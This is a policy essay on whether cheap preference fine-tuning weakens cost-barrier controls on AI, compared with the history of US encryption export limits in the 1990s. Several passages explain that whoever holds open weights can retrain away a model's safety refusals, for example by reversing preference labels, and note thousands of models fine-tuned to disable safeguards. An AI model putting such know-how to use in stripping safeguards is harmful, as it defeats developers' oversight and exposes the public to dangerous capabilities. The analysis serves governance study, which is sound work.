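# Cheap preference fine-tuning and the durability of capability controls: what 1990s encryption export limits show

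## Preference fine-tuning and the idea of a cost barrier

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which developers show an AI model pairs of answers to the same request, mark one answer in each pair as better, and adjust the model until it favours the better kind. Developers use it to make a model clear and helpful, and to make it refuse dangerous requests. It costs far less than building the model. This matters outside the industry because several rules for advanced AI rely on a *cost barrier*, meaning protection that exists only because an action is too expensive for most actors. If a cheap step late in training can make a safe model dangerous, officials who watch only the expensive steps will miss it. The limits that the United States kept on encryption exports until 2000 are a historical test of this concern.

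### How a model gains an ability and then a refusal

A language model is a program built around billions of numbers, called *weights*, which determine what text it produces in response to its input. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights. Suppose someone asks a model how to make a toxic gas from supermarket products. Early in training, the model produces nonsense. Later it can give the correct chemistry, and by the time it is released to the public, it refuses to answer. The chemistry and the refusal come from different stages of training, and the costs of those stages differ greatly.

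A model acquires its knowledge of chemistry during *pretraining*, when developers run text through it and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the usual quantity of text as between 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens. That much text is likely to include textbooks and forum posts about reactive chemicals, and a model that predicts their sentences well has picked up some of their content. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It also says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data, staff and computing power.

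Developers count this computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 of these chips about a year. The largest runs probably passed that size in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

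Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues documents more readily than it answers questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Given the chemistry question, a base model might continue with a correct recipe or with four more exam-style questions. It is able to answer but does so unreliably, and it has not yet been trained to refuse.

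All later training is *post-training*, which Lambert divides into three kinds. *Instruction tuning* trains the model on examples of requests followed by good answers, after which it answers the chemistry question directly. Preference fine-tuning then uses comparisons between replies. The developer collects two replies to the question, one that gives the recipe and one that declines and explains the danger. A person or another AI model marks the refusal as better. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, either through a separate scoring model or directly from the pairs, to make replies like the refusal more likely and replies like the recipe less likely. The newest kind, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests.

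*Safety training* is post-training meant to make a model refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. The chemistry refusal is an example that uses preference fine-tuning. Comparisons suit this purpose because they act on the whole reply and show the model what to avoid as well as what to prefer. Lambert reports that the resulting behaviour carries over to new subjects far better than the effects of instruction tuning do.

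Preference fine-tuning changes which replies a model tends to give, but it isn't designed to erase the model's knowledge of chemistry. Another round with the preference labels reversed can push the tendency back.

### Who is able to retrain the model

Whoever holds the weights can run that second round. Users of a *hosted model* send requests to the developer's or a cloud company's servers, where the weights stay. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run them on their own machines and change them.

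Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access levels, from models no outsider can access to models published with all their data and code. One intermediate level lets customers fine-tune a hosted model through the developer's interface. The job runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can inspect the training examples and refuse the job. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists a host's other controls: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, revoking access and discontinuing the model. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy.

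The loss is permanent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which stops casual users but does not remove existing copies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

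The company that hosts the chemistry model can enforce its refusal, but it doesn't control the open-weight version, where the refusal is protected by the difficulty and expense of retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue, however, that serving and fine-tuning the very largest open models still takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Their point depends on current model sizes and chip prices. Any cost barrier depends on conditions like these, so it can disappear without anyone breaking a rule.

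### Three assumptions behind a cost barrier

A *capability control* is a rule or measure meant to limit who can obtain or use a dangerous technical ability. Some capability controls have nothing to do with price, such as a host's identity checks on its customers. Those that depend on a cost barrier rest on the assumptions that dangerous ability is expensive to create, that the expense keeps the actors few and visible, and that later changes to a model are minor.

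The case for a cost barrier starts from the observation that models trained with more computation tend to predict text better. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Heim and Koessler defend this reasoning as a basis for regulation but concede that each step is imperfect and that computation is "a very crude proxy for risk". More computation also costs more money. On their fairly optimistic assumption about chip rental, the final training run alone cost about $7 million in 2024 for 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶. Lawmakers can therefore set a threshold in either computation or dollars. Most have chosen a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a threshold of $100 million in training cost, according to *The California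 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

High training costs help a regulator only if they also limit the number of organisations to watch. Few organisations can pay for a frontier training run, and those that do need large data centres full of chips from a handful of suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing power feasible to govern: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. This kind of visibility applies to training but not to use. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He concludes that a training threshold remains effective as long as advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models that anyone can train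 below the threshold stay harmless.

The belief that changes after pretraining are minor is easy to overlook because it is usually implicit in a decision about what computation to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining. They observe that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much computation, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Remeasuring for every adapted version would also burden many small developers. The share has since grown for some models but remains small; Lambert puts it at about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025.

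A training step that uses little computation can still have a large effect. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation. They want regulators to catch this by testing the finished model's abilities, using the threshold only as a first filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses nearly the same figure for fine-tuning, less than 1% of pretraining computation, but lists fine-tuning among the things that weaken compute thresholds. Both readings of the number are fair, because a step that adds 1% to the bill hardly changes the total and is therefore one that many people can afford. The assumption requires "minor" to mean harmless as well as cheap, but the percentage is evidence only that fine-tuning is cheap. Barnett abandons the assumption altogether by including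 in his category of catastrophically dangerous systems any model that someone could modify into one.

### Creating an ability and changing its use

Discussions of what a dangerous model costs tend to combine two separate costs. The first is the cost of creating an ability, which in the chemistry example covers everything it took to produce a model that can describe the reactions. The second is the cost of changing how a model uses an ability it already has, which here means making it refuse the question or stop refusing. Someone who downloads the open-weight chemistry model and trains away the refusal pays only the second cost, because the developer has already paid the first.

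How far apart the prices lie depends on how much of a model's competence is in place before post-training begins. An influential answer, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, holds that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that later stages teach it mainly which style and format to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this loose idea into something measurable. Take a task T and a target score δ. They define the task's complexity, C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score. They then let the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting those towards its length, and write the new minimum as C(T_δ | θ). The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

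I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If the hypothesis is right, there are many tasks for which C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is tiny.

No one can compute the shortest program exactly, so the team built short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length. Each program contained compressed training examples, a small set of extra weights, or only a prompt. Across three open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. By comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

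This is good but incomplete evidence that the two prices are separate. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result applies to refusals only by analogy. Kilobytes measure how much information a program contains, and even a short program can take a lot of compute to find. In the experiments, reaching the best scores with weights that had only been pretrained typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude. A developer who releases a post-trained model also gives away the benefit of that post-training.

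Lambert prefers to describe post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the base model already has. He compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, which limits how much faster a team can make the car over a season. When the Allen Institute for AI redid only the post-training of OLMoE, a small model, its average score on a set of common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Lambert rejects the stronger claim that post-training changes only a model's style, and he expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for light post-training that specialises an existing model. In his 2026 lecture, he leaves open whether the heavy reinforcement learning now used on frontier models draws out existing abilities or teaches new ones.

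Cheap fine-tuning thus directly lowers the cost of changing a model's behaviour, but it only partly lowers the cost of creating an ability. Preference fine-tuning mostly works by favouring some of the replies a model can already produce, so ranking pairs of wrong answers will not teach chemistry to a model that never learned it. The simplest way to avoid the full cost of creating an ability is to download open weights. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Another way is *distillation*, in which a developer fine-tunes a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. They report that researchers have made highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it spreads abilities without extending the frontier. Separately, *algorithmic progress*, the improvement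 in methods that lowers the computation needed for a given ability, keeps reducing the cost of creating one. Barnett collects estimates of this progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Encryption as a test case

Encryption converts information into a coded form that only someone with the right *key* can read. A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the *key length* is the number of bits. An eavesdropper without the key can always try every possible key until one works, which is called *brute-force search*. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key, the length that American officials approved most readily for export in the 1990s, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and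 about 10²² years for a 128-bit key, though the longer keys add almost no work for the user.

The American limits make a natural test because a government tried for many years to contain a technology that had obvious civilian uses and existed largely as software, which anyone with a copy could copy again. The limits used a numerical cutoff, as compute thresholds do. The episode is also over, so its causes can be studied. Possible reasons the limits failed include cheaper computing, *foreign availability* (the existence of comparable products from suppliers outside the controlling country), and pressure from companies that were losing sales. These explanations have different implications for AI. If cheap computing was decisive, the falling price of fine-tuning is a direct warning. If foreign availability was decisive, it matters more how many countries have developers willing to publish the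 weights of capable models.

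## How the United States limited exported encryption

American officials limited exported encryption by controlling the sale of finished products to foreigners. These limits did not depend on encryption being difficult to build or use. From the late 1970s anyone could read the mathematics in published papers, and long keys took little computing power. For years the controls kept strong encryption out of most of the software that people bought, even inside the United States.

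### Licensing encryption as a weapon

When the Cold War export rules took shape, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armed forces. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that the US government therefore classed all such equipment as munitions, whatever its function or intended use. The State Department controlled munitions exports and took advice on encryption from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Commerce Department controlled exports of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under much looser rules.

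A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad had to apply for a licence that named the product and the actual customer. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would take to buy a major computer system. Manufacturers that sold through resellers often couldn't name the customer, because they didn't know who the final buyer was. From 1983 the State Department also issued licences that let a foreign distributor supply several users, but it still had to approve each arrangement.

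The Commerce and State Departments had very different powers. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress requested from a panel of sixteen experts, compares them. Commerce officials had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreign suppliers offered something equivalent. Exporters could challenge their decisions before a judge. State Department officials could take as long as they needed and could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest. Sometimes their reasons were classified, so the applicant never learned them.

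State Department officials also did not have to consider whether refusing a sale would achieve anything. They could block a sale they judged militarily unwise even if the customer could buy similar equipment elsewhere the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* confirms that the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the munitions list, did not require officials to consider foreign availability, and that no court could review the decision to call a product a munition.

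Officials did not expect to stop the spread of encryption for good. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to read foreign communications would decline in the long run whatever they did. The council's panel concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. The State Department made exceptions where strong encryption served American interests. Banks could buy products of any strength for money transfers, and foreign offices of American companies could usually get a licence for encryption stronger than the normal limit.

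### The 40-bit arrangement of 1992

As more computers communicated with each other, makers of ordinary office software wanted to include encryption, but getting a licence for each customer was impractical for a firm selling thousands of copies through shops. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department reached a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. The government would quickly approve mass-market programs that used either of two of the company's secret algorithms, RC2 and RC4, with keys of no more than 40 bits. After one review, such a program moved to the Commerce Department's list, and its maker could sell it abroad far more freely.

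The State Department checked compliance by sending the company some data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product, and officials compared the result with the correct answer. The other conditions concerned use after the sale. The product had to prevent users from altering the encryption or lengthening the keys, and a program that contained both algorithms was not allowed to run the same data through both.

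Because of this worry about later changes, officials often released a finished program but kept its source code, the human-readable version that a programmer can easily edit, on the munitions list. They even claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where a user could plug some in. In effect, they treated a product that a customer could easily make strong as if it were already strong. Barnett's proposal to count any AI model that someone could modify into a dangerous one follows the same reasoning.

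The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that either side liked it. A 1992 personal computer could break a 40-bit message in about a month, so the keys were too weak to protect product plans or personnel records. Yet even weak encryption would have hurt the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. When few people encrypt, encryption marks a message as interesting, but when many do, the equipment has to store far more than anyone can examine.

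### Clipper and the idea of a spare key

A limit on key length weakens a product against every eavesdropper, including criminals and foreign spies. The Clinton administration looked for a way to let people have strong encryption that only the government could get around. It had in mind an encrypted telephone that AT&T had announced in 1992, which used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit algorithm that the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. If such telephones sold well, police would hear only noise on their wiretaps.

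On 16 April 1993 the White House announced an alternative, which became known as Clipper, after its chip. The chip encrypted calls with an 80-bit key, which has about 17 million times as many possible values as a 56-bit key. Under an arrangement called *key escrow*, federal agencies would hold a spare key for each device, split into parts, and investigators with legal authority could obtain the parts and decrypt the calls. Companies would not have to adopt Clipper, but products that used it would be exportable despite their long keys.

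According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), nearly everyone who sent the government written comments opposed the proposal. The government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994 anyway, and few buyers wanted it. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, lists complaints that the algorithm was secret, so outside experts could not check it; that the system needed special hardware; that companies could not use their own methods; and that the government held the keys. The chip also did not help users who had lost access to their own data, the one reason a business might have wanted a spare key.

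In August 1995 the administration tried again, offering to allow exports of software with 64-bit keys if an approved party, which could now be a private company, held the spare keys. The offer did not include the unlimited key lengths or immediate relief that software makers wanted.

### The bargain of 1996

By the summer of 1996 Congress was considering bills to lift the controls, and the administration needed a policy that industry might accept. That September, CIA director Deutch sent the White House a long memorandum and, four days later, a shorter one titled *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (Deutch, 1996). In both, he recommended letting companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in *key recovery*, the new name for escrow. He explained that the government was using export rules to pursue a partly domestic aim because it had no controls on encryption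 at home and he did not believe legislators would ban private use. Export controls were "our principal lever," he wrote, because companies wanted products that would work worldwide.

The Justice Department objected because it doubted that companies would keep their promises without a law to compel them. The White House science office objected that the government would find it hard to end 56-bit exports once it had allowed them, especially if foreign firms were selling similar products. Deutch replied to the science office that the two-year limit would show that the government was serious.

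Vice President Al Gore announced the terms on 1 October in a statement released by the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996). A company would submit its product for a single review, along with a plan for developing and selling key recovery. If officials accepted the plan, they would issue a six-month licence for 56-bit exports and renew it as long as the company met agreed milestones. After two years, companies could no longer export 56-bit products without key recovery. Products with key recovery could be exported with keys of any length from the start, and existing 40-bit products would stay exportable.

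Gore also promised to stop treating commercial encryption as a munition and to move control of its export to the Commerce Department. Companies had wanted this for years because they expected Commerce to be faster and more predictable, and Deutch had called the transfer a "carrot". The move changed less than they had hoped. In the executive order governing it, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. He exempted encryption from the requirement that Commerce officials consider foreign availability, which had most clearly set Commerce's system apart from the State Department's. He also gave the Justice Department a vote on licences. Diffie and Landau add that the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too.

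The bargain had some early success. Denning reports that by the end of January 1997, forty-eight companies had joined an alliance to develop a standard for key recovery, and three had received licences for strong encryption under the new rules. But in September 1998 the administration announced that exporters of 56-bit encryption would no longer need a key-recovery plan, and the exports continued without the promises, much as the science office had feared.

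The high approval rates from this period are a poor guide to how much the controls restrained companies, because they leave out products that companies never submitted. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* counts 1,753 applications in the 1998 fiscal year, of which officials approved 1,575, refused 13 and returned 165 without a decision. Two years earlier, officials had told the National Research Council that they approved nearly every application, and companies replied that they did not apply when preliminary talks had gone badly. The official waiting times were also incomplete, because officials started counting at the formal application, after the company and the NSA had already negotiated the changes that the product needed.

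### Why companies sold weak encryption at home

American companies could legally sell strong encryption to Americans, but many sold them weak encryption for commercial reasons that built on one another.

American producers of information technology could not afford to give up foreign customers. Reinsch (1996), a senior Commerce Department official, told the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* that these producers earned roughly half their revenue from exports. A program that could not be exported would therefore lose about half its potential market.

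Companies also could not easily ship a program without encryption and let each customer add it later. Diffie and Landau point out that people buy systems for purposes other than security, such as sending messages or keeping accounts, and that security works well only if designers build it in with those functions from the start. The export rules made later additions even harder, because an ordinary program could be classified as a munition if it had an interface for adding a customer's own encryption. One company told the National Research Council that it avoided separating the encryption from the rest of its code, even internally, in case a reviewer objected.

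A company could still have made one version for Americans and another for everyone else. Writing the second version was fairly cheap, but most of the expense came from marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining two products. Selling a stronger version in America also showed foreign customers that theirs was second-best. And the stronger version often gave its owner no benefit in international use. Denning describes how products with different key lengths negotiated the strongest method they shared, so an American program with 128-bit keys dropped to 40 bits when it contacted an export copy. She presents this as evidence that the two kinds of product could coexist. Technically they could, but the drop to 40 bits also gave an American firm with foreign customers less reason to pay for the stronger version.

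The simplest course was therefore to sell one product everywhere, with encryption weak enough to export. The National Research Council called this a "lowest common denominator" and gave examples. Netscape offered Navigator, one of the main early web browsers, with strong encryption in shops and weak encryption as a download. The download was so much more convenient that most American users had the weak version. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the council expected that many would not. Reinsch said the vast majority of general-purpose products with encryption were designed specifically to qualify for export.

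Firms that sold only security products were an exception. They could hardly weaken the security their customers were buying, so many kept the strong product and sold it only in the United States. Americans who looked for strong encryption could therefore find it throughout the period. The controls mainly affected the much larger number who used whatever encryption came with their software.

This domestic effect was at least partly deliberate. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use export controls as much for their effect on the American market as for their effect abroad, and Deutch's memorandum supports their claim, at least for 1996. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls might well have slowed the sale of encryption in the United States.

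The size of the effect is harder to establish. Few people used encryption anywhere in the mid-1990s, and the panel could not separate the influence of the controls from a lack of interest in security, though it thought both probably contributed. Diffie and Landau also acknowledge that companies would have paid to produce two versions if enough Americans had demanded strong security. The controls were effective partly because most customers were not yet asking for the strong security that companies left out.

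### Controlling research and controlling deployment

The government had first tried to control knowledge of cryptography. In the late 1970s, academic researchers made major advances in the field, including public-key methods. The NSA sought authority like that which the government claimed over nuclear weapons research, where a discovery is secret from the moment someone makes it. An NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break the export laws. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the government later lifted the order.

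The NSA then hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication. The committee proposed only a voluntary review, in which researchers could send their papers to the agency for comment before publishing. The review began in 1980. The National Research Council found that the NSA had asked for few changes since then, and that the arrangement seemed to have had no lasting effect on research.

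Diffie and Landau call the campaign against research a dramatic failure and contrast it with the control of *deployment*, meaning the use of encryption in the products people have. The government would have had to silence researchers to suppress an idea, and they had little to lose by publishing and a constitutional right to speak. But it could slow deployment just by influencing a fairly small number of companies that had foreign sales to protect and needed permission to export. A student could learn from a journal how a strong cipher worked and still write every email on a program that used a weak one.

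They conclude that export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years in which the United States relied on them. That figure probably overstates the licensing system's effect. By their own account, the early market was almost entirely military, so for the first two or three decades officials had little commercial demand to hold back. Serious business interest dates from the 1970s, so the controls held it back for closer to fifteen years than forty.

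Whether the export limits worked also depends on what counts as success. The National Research Council noted that the major powers designed their own ciphers and that some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. American export rules could do nothing about either, but they could keep strong encryption rare. The panel made this point about Pretty Good Privacy, a free email encryption program that spread abroad over the internet despite the limits. It said that two copies in foreign hands would not threaten national security, but 20 million might. An agency that collects messages in bulk can tolerate a few it cannot read, but a government trying to keep the recipe for a toxic gas from poisoners fails if even one of them gets it.

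## Why the encryption limits were abandoned

On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that American companies could soon sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most of the world. In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, McCullagh (1999) asked why Attorney General Janet Reno now accepted foreign sales when she had warned Congress about encryption as recently as July. Reno and the deputy secretary of defense took part in the White House briefing where officials presented the new policy (*Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999).

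By the time officials gave way in 1999, the controls had outlasted the publication of the mathematics, the failure of Clipper and years of complaints from software companies. A good explanation has to account for the timing of the change as well as its direction, so something that was already true in 1980 can't be the only reason.

### Strong encryption was cheap all along

In January 1996 seven cryptographers and computer scientists published a short report, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996). They pointed out that the small amount of extra computing needed for a long key hardly mattered in many applications, since compressing a voice call or a picture before encrypting it took far more computing than the encryption did. They saw no economic reason to give ordinary messages weaker protection than secret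 ones.

Strengthening an old algorithm was easy too. Triple DES runs the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard three times with different keys, which gives an effective key of 112 or 168 bits and takes roughly three times the computation.

Strong encryption was already cheap before the 1990s. IBM's original version of DES had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), and the key shrank to 56 bits before the government adopted the standard in 1977. So the low cost of strong encryption cannot explain why the limits ended when they did. But it does mean that once a company was allowed to sell long keys, expense did not stop it from doing so.

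It also shaped what customers asked for. Diffie and Landau report that by 1998 users around the world had come to expect 128-bit encryption. Specialists argued that encryption need not be stronger than the rest of a system, but buyers saw no reason to accept weaker encryption when stronger encryption cost the same.

### Breaking short keys became cheap

The price that fell during the 1990s was the price of attacking a short key. Blaze and his co-authors worked out what an attacker could do at late-1995 prices with two kinds of equipment. One was a programmable chip, which anyone could buy and configure to test keys. The other was a custom chip designed for nothing else, which was far faster for the money but made sense only in large quantities. Their estimates give the average time to find a key:

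| Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | One programmable chip on a card | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

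If the $400 card ran constantly for three years, breaking each 40-bit key would cost about eight cents. Breaking a 56-bit key would cost $5,000 with programmable chips and $38 with custom ones. Some attackers would pay nothing, like the two French graduate students who had recently broken the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's browser in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members wanted looser export rules, supported the one-day meeting behind the report, but the figures for the small card are easy to check. A chip that tests 30 million keys a second tries half of the 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in about five hours. The figures for custom chips were less certain, because nobody had publicly built such a machine.

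The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to break DES encryption in 1998. It connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips, and the project took less than a year and cost less than $250,000. In July the machine won a public contest by finding a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers connected over the internet. EFF said it wanted to refute officials who claimed that breaking a single DES message would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers several months.

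The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. An average search would have taken nearly five days, about 40 times as long as the three hours that Blaze and his colleagues had estimated for a slightly larger budget, so their custom-chip prices were optimistic for a first attempt. The difference hardly mattered to a bank or a drug company, because a small nonprofit had shown that it could read messages protected by the government's own standard.

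Cheap key searches harmed the customers who had bought products approved for export. They did not directly harm the intelligence agencies, which could only benefit when short keys became easier to break. A limit on key length could satisfy both groups only if the NSA could break keys of that length and criminals and business rivals could not. The table shows how narrow the range of such lengths was. An agency with $300 million has a thousand times the budget of a firm with $300,000, but this lets it break keys only ten bits longer in the same time. Blaze and his colleagues assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, and each doubling takes one bit off the protection of any fixed key. On that assumption, the firm would match the agency's present ability in 15 years.

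They recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed immediate protection, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. They chose these lengths to keep out intelligence agencies as well as companies, so adopting them would have defeated the purpose of the controls. Instead, the government freed 56-bit exports two months after the contest. The timing suggests a connection, but the two-year arrangement for 56-bit products was about to expire anyway.

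### Foreign products and lost sales

American software companies argued that foreign firms would sell the encryption products that American firms could not export. In January 1996 the government released its own study of the question. Commerce Department officials examined how the export limits affected American industry, and the NSA examined foreign products. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996), export controls in the United States and elsewhere were slowing the market's growth, and some foreign products gave less protection than their makers advertised.

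The study also found that American software still dominated world markets, but that this position was vulnerable because customers could not judge how strong a product was. A foreign program labeled "DES" could win a sale regardless of its actual strength. The Bureau of Export Administration admitted that no definitive statistics existed on the size of the American market for encryption software, and its description of that market relied heavily on interviews and expert opinion.

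Thirteen large technology companies published a much more alarming estimate at about the same time. According to a news report that Bridges (1996) sent to a mailing list, they expected the export limits to cost American firms up to $60 billion in 2000, or 30% of the $200 billion in computer system sales forecast for that year. The companies had an obvious interest in a large number, just as the NSA, which co-wrote the more reassuring study, had an interest in a small one. The companies' estimate covers sales of entire computer systems, so it is plausible only if many buyers would have taken whole orders elsewhere to get strong encryption.

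Counts of foreign products are firmer evidence, at least for the claim that alternatives existed. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began keeping a list in 1993 and presented its results to Congress. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries, along with 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) updated the foreign part of the list. Most of the new entries came from web searches, and the other sources were trade magazines, buyers' guides, and requests posted to newsgroups and mailing lists. By May 1999 the list had 805 foreign products from 35 countries, with the most from the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada. At least 167 used algorithms with longer keys than DES, such as Triple DES or the Swiss 128-bit cipher IDEA.

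Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for a security company. The survey also counted each product once, regardless of how many people used it, so the total doesn't measure foreign firms' market share. Only about a fifth of the products clearly offered encryption stronger than DES.

Even so, the surveys refuted the official claim that foreign encryption products did not exist. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, recalls that the administration first made this claim and then, when surveys found hundreds of such products, dismissed them as bad. He thought expertise was as widespread as the products. When the government invited designs for a successor to DES in 1997, ten of the fifteen submissions came from outside the United States.

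The German company Brokat illustrates the commercial damage better than any figure for total losses. Hoffman and his co-authors quote a 1998 account of the company by a committee that advised the President on encryption exports. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so Brokat supplied it. Within about four years, the company had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, but it attracted customers because American companies could not offer it, and Brokat then sold those customers its other products. The committee called the difference between American and foreign rules a serious factor in the success of security companies, but not the only one.

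American officials could still refuse export licences when foreign companies sold comparable products, and Clinton's 1996 order specifically allowed them to ignore those products. But foreign supply meant that each refusal cost American companies more and did less to keep strong encryption from the customer.

The administration tried to solve this problem by persuading other countries to adopt similar limits. In December 1998 it reached an agreement with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), members would stop controlling encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, or up to 64 bits in mass-market products. This loosened the rules for most products but tightened them for mass-market software, which members had previously been free to export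 with keys of any length.

Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the administration, but it depended on its members' goodwill, since each decides for itself how to apply the common list, and some had never restricted encryption exports. In 1999 a report prepared for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a network through which the United States and its English-speaking allies intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying for business advantage. Governments that had disagreed about encryption, from Denmark with no controls to France with strict ones, now agreed that they needed protection from American eavesdropping.

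In June 2000 the European Union ended export controls on encryption among its members and several close trading partners. The decision came nine months after the American announcement, so it cannot have prompted the American reform, but companies had expected the European change. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration carried out the American reform through *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which noted industry's concern about a European free-trade zone for encryption and promised a response if one appeared.

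### Source code that anyone could publish

One programmer, Philip Zimmermann, created Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), the free email program that had already spread abroad. Unlike a company that exported software, he had no foreign sales to protect. PGP combined well-known encryption methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, and the case then ended without charges or an explanation.

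Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision to abandon the limits. MIT Press printed PGP's complete source code in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, so that a buyer in another country could turn the pages back into a working program. The government did not challenge the book. Officials seem to have doubted that they could defend a ban on printed text under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press.

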